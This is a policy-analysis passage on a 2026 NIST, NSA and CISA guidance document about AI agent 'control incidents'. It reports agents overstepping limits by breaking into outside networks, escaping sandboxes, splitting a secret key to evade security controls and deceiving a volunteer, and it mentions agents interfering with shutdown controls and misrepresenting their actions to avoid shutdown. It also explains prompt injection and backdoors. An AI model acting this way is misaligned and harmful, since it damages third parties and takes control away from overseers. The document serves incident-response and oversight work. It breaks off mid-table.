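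Senator Ted Budd drew a similar distinction in June, crediting the NSA with the expertise to deal with technology theft and attacks by hostile states, and the NIST center with helping companies and outside researchers monitor and understand AI (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The NIST center's position is less secure than that of the NSA's center. Congress required the NSA to have its center, whereas NIST's began as an executive decision, so a later administration could rename it again or close it. A bill from the Office of Representative Lieu includes a section on the NIST center that would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

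### Who can give an AI developer orders?

The table compares the three bodies from the point of view of a private developer whose agent has caused an incident.

| Body | Whom it serves | What it knows | What it can do in an incident | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA SISC | Agencies with national security systems; defense contractors | Classified intelligence on foreign spies and hackers | Share warnings and help to establish whether a foreign state is behind a break-in | A developer to open its models or records |
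| CISA | Civilian federal agencies; critical infrastructure | Victims' reports and the results of its own simulated attacks | Send responders on request, warn others, direct civilian agencies to disconnect a product | A developer to stop an agent or accept help |
| NIST CAISSI | AI developers and evaluators; other agencies | How models behave in tests, sometimes before release | Advise on a model's known abilities and turn lessons into guidance | A developer to submit a model or follow the guidance |

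The NSA's and CISA's binding powers apply to federal agencies. NIST's security standards can also bind agencies, but private companies follow them voluntarily unless a contract or regulator requires them. CISA has a narrow power to subpoena information from private companies, though it can't use these subpoenas to shut anything down. A 2021 law lets it subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system linked to critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the owner. Once the rule under the 2022 reporting law is in force, CISA will also be able to subpoena companies that fail to submit a required incident report.

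The federal government has nevertheless forced a developer to withdraw two of its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both on 12 June to comply, and they became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). NIST is part of the same department, but another branch, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls. More than a hundred technology executives wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, rather than to the heads of the NSA, CISA or NIST, to have the ban lifted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

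The NSA may still have had a part in the story. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Mythos 5 had broken into NSA systems during controlled tests. Citing unofficial sources, the trade site says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and that the company refused. If the report is right, the evidence of danger came from tests on the NSA's systems, but the order had to come from a department with the power to give one. Similarly, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation put pressure on Anthropic through military purchasing, and that decision belonged to the department, not to the NSA center within it.

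An agency can also get companies to comply without issuing an order. In early December, Reuters reported that AI companies had paused research on cryptography under pressure from the NSA, which was reportedly considering sweeping restrictions on the field. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. A developer that wants government contracts, intelligence warnings and permission to export has good reasons to agree to such a request, and would have the same reasons to agree if the NSA made a request about an AI agent.

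## Why did the NSA and CISA join NIST in writing the practices?

The three agencies did not explain in the October practices or the NSA's press release why they wrote the document together. The most likely reason is that an agent acting without instructions can break into another organization's network, and the NSA and CISA deal with break-ins. Policy documents from the previous 15 months support that explanation and show that the White House had already involved both agencies in its work on the most advanced models. NIST probably led the writing, although one press account presented the NSA and CISA as the leads.

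### What the agencies said

In their introduction, NIST, NSA and CISA attribute what is new about these incidents mainly to the "agentic nature and advanced cyber capabilities" of the latest systems, meaning that the systems act on their own and are good at hacking. An agent with both abilities can carry out an entire attack by itself. An agent that can't hack usually can't get past a login page, and a skilled model that only answers questions needs a person to carry out the attack. The agencies want to help AI developers prevent, prepare for and respond quickly to cases in which systems "do not act as intended or authorized".

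This comes close to explaining why a security agency helped write the practices, since security agencies deal with hacking. It doesn't explain why two of them took part or what each contributed.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) argued that organizations must be prepared for control incidents, "especially during testing", because the use of AI is escalating. It also singled out the defenders of national security systems and the defense industry, whom the NSA center exists to serve. That mission explains why the agency would promote the guidance, but not why it helped write it, and the NSA did not describe how it came to be an author.

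### The AI Action Plan's assignment

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House gave federal agencies many tasks, including preparing for AI incidents. It reasoned that AI systems may fail, and that the government should limit the resulting damage to critical services and infrastructure. It wanted agencies to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine", meaning the procedures that response teams already follow.

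NIST and its AI center got the leading role in working with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into standards, best practices and the technical capabilities of response teams. Those capabilities include "fly-away kits", gear that a team keeps packed so it can leave for a victim's site at once. The White House also wanted changes to CISA's playbooks, which set out step by step how federal agencies handle incidents and vulnerabilities. The new versions would cover AI systems and require an agency's security chief to consult its AI and privacy officials and the NIST center.

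Under the White House plan, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence were to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but this part of the plan does not mention it. Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was also to advise private companies on how to respond to AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities. The plan therefore gives NIST and CISA a clear basis for writing the October practices, but it gives the NSA very little.

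NIST treated the plan as its assignment. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the passage on NIST under the heading "NIST Tasking" in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for NIST's May workshop. They proposed that NIST start by updating practices for attacks on AI and writing recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction. The October practices resemble the malfunction part of that proposal, but Raunak and Cihon did not list the NSA or CISA as partners in either task. If the practices grew out of this proposal, the two agencies may have joined only between mid-May and mid-October. The June order on advanced models and the disclosure of the summer's break-ins both came in those months.

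### The allied guide of May 2026

The NSA and CISA had already written about agents that misbehave without an attacker. Both co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NIST was not an author. The guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is for organizations that build or use agents, particularly in government and critical infrastructure.

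Much of the guide deals with attackers, such as someone who hides instructions in an email to make an agent download malware. But it also has a section on "behaviour risks", some of which need no attacker. In one example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The guide also warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Even in this section, though, the first scenario involves a malicious insider who gets a software update agent to delete firewall logs.

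In their guide to deploying AI agents safely, the US government and its allies recommend handling AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the guide's central message is that agents do not require an entirely new security discipline. Agencies that hold this view have good reason to take part when NIST writes about agents, and would want the result to build on existing cybersecurity guidance, as the October practices do.

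In the May guide, the authors admit that security practices for agents are still immature. Until those practices improve, they want organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", and to put containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. In October, the NSA and CISA joined NIST in telling operators to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently. This assumption is more specific and more alarming than the one in May, and the companies had disclosed the summer's break-ins in the meantime. But those break-ins can't have started the agencies' interest, because the guide came out more than two months before Hugging Face announced that an agent had attacked it.

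The guide recommended that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That recommendation was of little use to AI developers, who have to give a model dangerous tasks to find out how dangerous it is. They need advice on doing that safely, which the October practices offer.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides when a model's hacking ability is advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and other officials. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury Department had 60 days to develop classified tests of that ability. They also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted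 partners.

NIST has a smaller part in this work. The order requires the three agencies only to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director. In the Action Plan, the White House had put NIST's AI center in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. The center still leads unclassified evaluations, but the June order gave classified testing of models' hacking ability to the security agencies and the Treasury.

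The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are found and fixes are distributed. The government named it Gold Eagle, and CDO Magazine lists CISA and the Department of War among the White House's partners in running it.

None of these tasks concerns actions that an agent takes without being told to. The order mentions AI agents only in its section on criminal law, where Trump tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order is good evidence that the White House wanted the NSA and CISA involved with the most capable models, but it did not assign them to write the October practices.

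The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as part of a wider pattern, in which the administration appears to be governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and government purchasing, without creating a regulatory regime for it. If so, the NSA and CISA were likely candidates to help write almost any federal document on dangerous behavior by advanced models, and their part in this one needs less explanation.

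### How strong are the likely reasons?

Agents' ability to break into other people's networks is the best supported reason, partly because the agencies come close to giving it themselves. In a footnote to their definition of a control incident, they note that an agent could cause a cybersecurity incident during one, for example by breaking into an outsider's system. All three consequences that the NSA listed in its press release also concern computer security, and agents had broken into several organizations in the months before.

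The owner of a breached server first has to find out how the intruder got in, remove it and replace the stolen passwords, whether the intruder is a criminal or a developer's stray agent. CISA and the NSA have experience with that work. This reason doesn't cover everything in the document, though. In the same footnote, the agencies mention agents that operate physical equipment or make payments without permission, and neither security agency is an obvious authority on unauthorized payments.

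CISA may also have joined because victims and defenders already turn to it. It has rehearsed AI incidents with the companies concerned. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, a participant's account of one such exercise, lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among those who took part. Microsoft praised CISA's leadership in a statement the agency published after one of these exercises. So when the three agencies wrote the October practices, CISA already had working relationships with many of the organizations that would have to respond to an incident.

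CISA's position in 2026 was weaker than these exercises suggest. On 4 October, 12 days before the practices appeared, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA was absent from the project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). It was still absent a month later. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

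In May, former officials and industry leaders already feared that CISA could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for a wave of AI-driven attacks, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). After the June order, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the staff who had left CISA included key experts in AI security. CISA's acting director insisted, however, that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the order.

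CISA's authority over AI companies was also unsettled. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers an August report that urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which suggests that CISA did not already have that role. When Hugging Face discovered an intruder in July, it announced that it had gone to law enforcement. The reason is therefore only moderately strong, because it fits CISA's mission and past exercises better than it fits what is known of the summer's cases. Despite CISA's involvement, Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

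The NSA probably joined because it knows a lot about advanced hacking and is responsible for defense users. The June order is indirect evidence for the first reason, because the White House is unlikely to have put the NSA's director in charge of judging models' hacking ability if it thought another agency knew more. The text of the practices is weaker evidence, since much of the technical advice, such as limiting an agent's access and network connections, is familiar to any experienced security engineer. If the NSA contributed something from its classified work, a reader can't recognize it in an unclassified document.

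The NSA's interest in defense users is easier to document. In June 2026 Trump signed a memo to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, also set up a task force on running AI companies' models safely on the most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that the NSA center would provide most of the technical expertise.

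AI was becoming more prominent within the NSA as well. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency expected to begin the reorganization in October. An agency that expects AI agents on the networks it protects has an obvious interest in knowing how to stop them. Still, the October practices are mainly for developers and evaluators, while military and intelligence users are mostly deployers. Defense users therefore help explain why the NSA would want such guidance, but they explain less well why this document focuses on training and testing.

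The remaining explanation is that NIST needed partners because it writes standards and does not respond to incidents. That is true of NIST, but it explains little by itself. NIST has long published the standard guide to incident response without having a response team, and in the Action Plan the White House asked it to work with industry, not with other agencies' responders. The explanation is more convincing for the practices on coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, because an operator may need to call someone during an incident and NIST has no team to take the call.

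### Which agency led?

The document lists the NIST center first, then the NSA center, then CISA. The order isn't alphabetical, so it may reflect who did most of the work. The Action Plan had also given NIST the assignment, NIST had proposed recommendations on AI malfunctions in May, and the practices explicitly build on two NIST publications.

The evidence that CISA and the NSA led the work is weaker. The phrase "led by CISA and the NSA" appears in a one-sentence summary of the October article by Johnson. The article itself only lists the agencies, with CISA first, and gives no evidence about who led. Hale, who credited NIST and CISA, gives none either. Outside accounts often credit agencies imprecisely. The law firm Reed Smith described the May guide as a publication of CISA and the NSA, in collaboration with the other countries' agencies, although Australia's cyber center published it.

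In October the NSA announced that its center "joins" the NIST center, CISA "and others" in releasing the guidance. It appears to have announced the May guide in much the same way, judging by Security on Screen's headline, *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*, which refers to the Australian center by its initials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* also uses "joined" for Canada's part beside the Australians. In May, then, the word described an agency that supported another agency's publication, and the NSA used it again in October. The similar headline also suggests that the press office may have left the "others" unnamed in October simply because it reused a standard phrase.

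Each page of the practices carries the number PP-26-4396, followed by the month and version. This appears to be the format the NSA uses on its own information sheets, where "PP" comes before a two-digit year and a serial number. The NSA may have put the document through its own review for public release or prepared the final layout, but it could have done either without being the main author. NIST remains the most likely lead, though nothing published so far shows how much of the text each agency wrote.

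### Objections to an intelligence agency's involvement

The NSA's co-authorship seems to have drawn little public criticism. Critics have focused on the wider role the NSA and CISA received in June. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether either agency can do the work. It describes CISA as "in tatters", without a Senate-confirmed leader and facing a proposed budget cut of another $700 million. The NSA had largely escaped such cuts, but the Brennan Center argues that a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025 could hamper it. The institute wants Congress to set testing standards and establish clear leadership and accountability.

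These criticisms concern competence and political independence. A more basic objection would be that the NSA collects intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, so it could use models that are good at finding those weaknesses. A developer might hesitate to describe a break-in honestly to the NSA, because the agency could copy the technique.

The NSA's work with NIST has also drawn distrust before. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had included in a standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

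The comparison is limited because the generator's weakness was mathematical and few people could spot it. The October practices are advice in ordinary English, which security engineers can read and companies are free to ignore. Distrust of the NSA is a better argument against giving it things that outsiders can't inspect, such as early access to a model or the full records of what an agent did during a break-in.

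## How does a control incident differ from a cyberattack?

In a cyberattack, someone sets out to break in, steal or disrupt, whereas in a control incident, an AI agent oversteps its own operator's limits without anyone telling it to. The two can look identical from outside, since an agent that breaks into a database uses a hacker's methods and does the same damage. US incident responders mostly use a broader term, "cybersecurity incident", which covers almost any cyberattack and many control incidents.

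### The legal definition of an incident

Under section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an incident if it meets either a test about damage or a test about rules. Congress enacted this definition in 2014 for the computer systems of federal agencies, and NIST applies it to organizations of every kind.

An occurrence meets the damage test, regardless of motive, if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. An agent damages the confidentiality of another company's customer records by copying them, their integrity by altering or deleting them, and their availability by crashing the server so that staff can't get at them.

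An event meets the rules test if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An acceptable use policy sets out what people may do on an organization's computers. If an employee uploads work files to a forbidden website, the upload can meet this test even if no attacker is involved and nothing is lost.

NIST counted such cases as incidents long before there were AI agents. NIST (2008) included a category of incident called "inappropriate usage", in which a person breaks the rules for using a network or computer. NIST (2012) defined a security incident solely as a violation, or threatened violation, of an organization's policies or standard security practices.

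The current edition of NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), repeats the legal definition. It then gives seven examples, from ransomware to tampering with a supplier's software, and an attacker carries out every one. A responder who learns the job from this guide sees no example of an incident without an attacker, although the definition allows for one.

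### How NIST divided AI incidents in May

NIST announced that its workshop on 14 May 2026 would discuss incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories and explained them in terms of grammar. AI is the object when someone steals a model, corrupts its training data or feeds it malicious input, and the subject when an AI system causes harm because it malfunctions or someone misuses it.

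For attacks on AI, Raunak and Cihon borrowed a working definition from CISA's playbook on AI security incidents, which applies the damage test to AI systems and leaves out the rules test. For misuse and malfunction, they required that an AI system's development, use or malfunction "caused harm", and suggested that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Their examples of misuse included criminals getting help with a biological weapon. They listed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as a malfunction. Reward hacking comes closest to the summer's break-ins, in which many of the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

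NIST planned a separate line of work for each category, but these did not cover an agent that slips out of its sandbox, looks around and damages nothing, because such an agent is neither under attack nor causing harm. Another talk that day, Nelson's (2026) *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, also left out this kind of case. It listed three roles for AI in an incident: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. A deceiver might write better phishing emails for an attacker, or help a defender by posing as a tempting target. A force-multiplier might run an attacker's whole campaign or help a defender spot intruders. In every role, someone is either attacking the AI or using it. Nelson, who led the writing of SP 800-61r3, also asked which real incidents called for new guidance. Two months later, Hugging Face announced that an agent had broken into its systems. By November,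 NIST's summary of the workshop report listed "unintended actions" beside misuse and malfunction.

### The October definition, clause by clause

In the October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's limits. The definition applies regardless of what harm follows.

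"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. An agent that attacks a practice server because its operator told it to is following instructions. If it then attacks a real company, that action is uninstructed, even though its task was hacking.

The limits can be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The UK's AISI never told its agents to leave real people alone, but an agent that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code still broke an implicit limit. But the operator must have imposed the limit "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An agent that writes a longer summary than its operator asked for has ignored an instruction without causing a control incident.

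A control incident "may or may not affect an external party". *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on the code-sharing platform GitHub while trying to obtain another team's work. The agent split the key into pieces to get past security controls. This could count as a control incident even if no outsider used the key.

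The agencies also count incidents that happen during an agent's development, evaluation or use. A customer's agent can therefore cause a control incident during ordinary business, although the document's title mentions only training and evaluation.

### Hijacked agents and planted backdoors

Agents read text that their operators did not write, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as though they came from the operator. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has built into a model and that a particular input triggers.

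In their first footnote, the agencies treat the agent's actions in both situations as instructed, and therefore not as "the primary cause" of a control incident. This makes sense because a hijacked agent is serving an attacker, and responders already know to look for attackers.

But the rule makes the label depend on the intentions of whoever wrote the text. Suppose an agent installing a program finds a web page that recommends deleting a folder first. The agent deletes the folder, which holds its operator's backups. If a saboteur wrote the page, the agent was following an adversary's instruction and the deletion is not a control incident. If a well-meaning hobbyist wrote it for a different kind of computer, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent, so the deletion is uninstructed. The operator loses the backups either way, and may never find out who wrote the page or why.

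### Source and target

The agencies compare the new term with the legal definition in their second footnote. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is "the target of a cybersecurity incident", so a single event can be both.

An event can also be a control incident or a cybersecurity incident without being both. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password causes a cybersecurity incident without any agent. An agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes a payment without permission can cause a control incident without damaging any data or computer. The agencies give these three agent actions as examples of unauthorized actions outside "cyber domains".

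The comparison works well for the damage test but poorly for the rules test. In a control incident, an agent has by definition broken a policy, control or security measure. If it broke a security policy, the event is a cybersecurity incident under the law's wording, whatever the target. The overlap is therefore larger than the footnote suggests. The control incidents outside the law's definition are mostly those where the agent broke a limit that defines its task but isn't about security. For instance, if a company sends an agent to buy printer paper and it orders a printer, the agent has exceeded its task but probably hasn't broken a security policy.

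It's also unclear whether an acceptable use policy applies to an agent, because NIST's 2008 category refers to "a person" breaking the rules. An organization could remove the doubt by naming agents in its policy.

Another odd example the agencies give of a non-cyber action is an agent exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error". Anthropic's and Google's agents used internet connections that people had left open by mistake and ended up inside other companies' computers, which is clearly a cybersecurity matter. The agencies may have meant only that a human mistake does not stop an event from being a control incident.

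### Near-misses

A near-miss here is an occurrence that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. The idea comes from industrial safety. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) traces it to Heinrich's work in 1931, when researchers saw an accident as a chain of events that people could prevent by removing a link. A near-miss resembles an accident with a few links missing. James Reason later compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. By studying near-misses, an organization can find some of the holes without having an accident.

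Security specialists have since applied the idea of a near-miss to attacks that fail. In 2016, thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment messages. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of at least $850 million. The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, defines a near-miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that someone prevented or that did not materialize. Even so, van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no clear definition of the term in cybersecurity, only lists of examples.

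Most of these uses treat a near-miss as an event that stops short of harm, but in the October practices it is one that stops short of compromising the operator's limits, which can happen long before any harm. The volunteer in AISI's test refused the malicious code, so a safety researcher might call the episode a near-miss. Under the October definition it looks like a full control incident, because the agent had already approached a real person under invented identities.

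The legal definition of an incident includes imminent danger as well as actual damage, which makes the terms harder to match. Responders could call a break-in attempt that failed at the last moment both a cybersecurity incident and a control near-miss. Congress used a narrower definition for the 2022 law on reporting by critical infrastructure companies, excluding occurrences that put systems in imminent but not actual danger.

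### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six simplified cases and assumes that each agent's actions are significant. The agencies settle some answers in their footnotes, and the others follow the most natural reading of the definitions.

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? | NIST's May 2026 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's server unasked | Yes | Yes, because it endangers that company's system | AI as subject |
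| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak files | No, because an adversary instructed it | Yes | AI as object |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No, because no agent acted uninstructed | Yes, because the weights are no longer confidential | AI as object |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorized | Yes | Only if it endangers a system or information, or breaks a law or a relevant policy | AI as subject, if harm results |
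| An agent exploits a technician's configuration mistake to exceed its task | Yes | Usually, though it depends on what the agent reaches | AI as subject, if harm results |
| A network filter blocks an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox | Usually a near-miss | Possibly, if the danger was imminent | Neither, because there was no attack and no harm |

The classification of the blocked attempt is the least certain. If the operator had explicitly told the agent not to try to leave, the attempt itself broke policy. One company could then record it as a control incident, and another as a near-miss because the filter worked.

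Cases like several of these have already occurred. Mawson reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including intrusions, financial transactions, and agents interfering with the controls for shutting them down. Some incidents involved deleting files and databases, which are hard to classify when the data belongs to the agent's own operator. The operator has lost the integrity and availability of the data, but if it gave the agent a password that allowed deletion, it is debatable whether the agent acted "without lawful authority". The rules test would settle the matter if the operator had a policy against such deletions. The October definition doesn't require deciding whether the agent had authority, because it depends only on whether the agent exceeded its limits uninstructed.

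### One intrusion and two sets of responders

Suppose a developer tells an agent to find a hidden file on a fictional retailer's server. Nobody has noticed that the test machine can reach the internet. The agent finds a real retailer with the same name, guesses a password and copies 500 customer records.

The retailer's responders see logins from an unfamiliar address and an unusually large request to the database. Somebody has taken confidential records without permission, so the responders declare a cybersecurity incident and classify it as a data breach. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering what is known about the attacker when deciding how urgently to respond. The responders would probably assume the attacker is a criminal. They can't tell that this is a control incident, because that depends on instructions stored at a company they may never have heard of.

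The developer's responders can read the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, so they can establish that nobody told it to attack a real company. They would call this a control incident that also caused a cybersecurity incident at the retailer. But the developer's own network alarms may not have gone off, because nobody broke into its network and nothing there was damaged or stolen.

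If the retailer traces the traffic and phones the developer, NIST's existing guide already applies. In it, Nelson and colleagues tell organizations to take such reports seriously, and give the example of a caller who claims that one of the organization's systems is attacking the caller's. Traditionally, a responder would suspect that an outsider had taken over the machine, but at an AI developer the responder now also has to ask which agents were running on it.

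The retailer therefore depends on the developer to find out what happened. This gives some support to Parnes's argument that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The new term describes the event from the operator's side, and a victim can't apply it without the operator's records.

### Where the boundary is unclear

When responders first notice an agent sending files to an unknown address, they may not know whether the cause is injected text, a stolen password or an agent acting without instructions. The October definition sorts these cases by cause, but it can take days or weeks to establish the cause. Until then, the operator would be wise to treat the event as both a possible control incident and a possible attack.

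An incident can also have more than one cause. For example, hidden text might tell an agent to copy a file, and when a security program blocks the copying, the agent might disable the program, which the attacker's text did not mention. The agencies write that an injection is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which allows for several causes, but they do not explain how to rank them. In 2008, NIST used the category "multiple component" for a single incident that encompassed two or more others, such as when malicious code gives an intruder access to one machine and the intruder then uses it to reach others. Responders could describe the agent's case in the same way, as an attack followed by a control incident.

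Agents that instruct each other raise a similar problem. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages and files for one another. If one agent posted a plan and another carried it out, someone could argue that the second had received instructions. The agencies do not address this directly, but their definition refers to "one or more" agents, and it would make little sense to exclude the largest known case because the agents coordinated. The more sensible reading is that an operator's own agents are not an "adversarial source" unless an attacker has taken over one of them.

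The agencies have not yet set a threshold for "significant." They say severity may depend on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a scoring method for future work. Until then, each organization has to decide for itself which incidents are significant. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. One company might record these as 53 control incidents, another as a single incident with 53 parts, and a third might decide that most of the uploads were too minor to count. Differences between the companies' totals would then reflect their counting rules more than their agents' behavior.

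The NSA's press release describes the term differently, as significant actions by an agent that have "real-world impacts" and go beyond what the user intended. An escape that affects only the developer's own test machines might not count as a real-world impact, although it clearly can be a control incident under the practices. The user may also be a different person from the operator, for example when a customer gives tasks to an agent that a software company runs. A hijacked agent acts outside its user's intent, so the NSA's wording would include prompt injections that the footnote excludes. Organizations should follow the formal definition in the practices, but someone who has read only the press release could easily report the wrong cases.

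### Was a new category needed?

A break-in at another company is already a cybersecurity incident under the legal definition, regardless of who or what broke in, so responders did not need a new category for it. The rules test also covers much of what can go wrong inside the developer's own network.

Joe Weiss, an engineer who specializes in industrial control systems, argues that responders focus on malice and overlook unintentional computer failures, even when the definition they use covers both. In Control Global's *Government and industry organizations’ gaps in understanding control system cybersecurity*, he quotes a definition from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that includes policy violations "whether resulting from malicious activity or not".

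One of Weiss's examples is the 1999 rupture of the Olympic gasoline pipeline, which killed three people. Excess network traffic slowed the pipeline's control computers until they stopped responding, and the staff could not keep the pressure from rising. Federal investigators concluded that the staff could probably have prevented the rupture if the computers had kept working, but their 88-page report does not contain the word "cyber". The example only partly supports Weiss, because the investigators identified the computer failure without calling the accident a cyber incident. The missing label may still have made the accident easier for security specialists elsewhere to overlook.

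The new category will probably help in a similar, limited way. It gives a developer a reason to record an escape that harmed nobody, and to check the agent's instructions and its other runs before spending a week searching for an intruder. It helps a victim much less, because the victim has to remove the intruder and repair the damage whichever category applies.

If the agencies had kept the old term and only added "uninstructed agent" to its list of possible causes, it would have left out agents that spend money or move machinery without permission, unless they also broke a law or a security rule. The change would have covered the summer's break-ins and spared organizations a second set of definitions.

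## Which practices come from cybersecurity incident response, and which are new?

In practices 1 to 7, the three agencies mostly recommend ordinary security work, such as limiting access, holding drills, keeping evidence and repairing systems before a restart. The new parts arise because the operator runs the agent. Unlike a company dealing with a hacker, the operator can instruct the agent, read its records and switch it off, and usually wants to run it again afterwards.

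### The inherited life cycle

*Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), the previous edition of SP 800-61, treated incident response as a repeating cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A team trains and buys tools, notices an intrusion and works out what happened, limits the damage, removes the intruder and restores the systems. It then discusses what went wrong and prepares better for the next time. Teaching material such as Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61* still covers these phases.

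CISA's forerunner contributed to NIST's incident guide 14 years before the October practices, through Tom Millar of the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA later took over that team's work.

NIST (2025) replaced that edition in April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons shared only at the end may come too late. Nelson and colleagues also stopped including detailed technical instructions, because the details change too often and differ too much between organizations for one fixed publication.

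They arranged their recommendations under the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0) instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, understanding risks and putting safeguards in place, which continue whether or not there is an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The October stages fit both models fairly well.

| October 2026 stage | 2012 phase | CSF 2.0 function |
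|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Preparation | Govern, Identify and Protect |
| Detect | Detection and analysis | Detect |
| Respond | Containment and eradication | Respond |
| Recover | Recovery, in the same phase as containment | Recover |
| Report | No phase of its own; notification came under detection and analysis | No function of its own; part of Detect, Respond and Recover |

The main structural change is that reporting now has its own stage. The October practices have no stage for post-incident activity. CSF 2.0 has an Improvement category under Identify, and organizations are supposed to work on it continuously.

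### How a code such as PR.AA-05 works

The agencies attach CSF codes to many of their recommendations. In PR.AA-05, "PR" stands for the Protect function, "AA" for the category on identity management, authentication and access control, and "05" for one entry in that category. Under this entry, the organization sets out in a policy who may use what, enforces and reviews those permissions, and gives nobody more access than necessary. The entry describes this result without prescribing a product or setting to achieve it.

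An engineer can look up the code in an online NIST tool that links CSF outcomes to specific safeguards in SP 800-53, a much longer NIST catalog. A company that already uses the framework will have people and records assigned to PR.AA-05, so it can add agents to its existing list of users and permissions without starting a new program.

Eight of the ten items in practice 1 have such codes.

| Item in practice 1 | Code | What the code covers |
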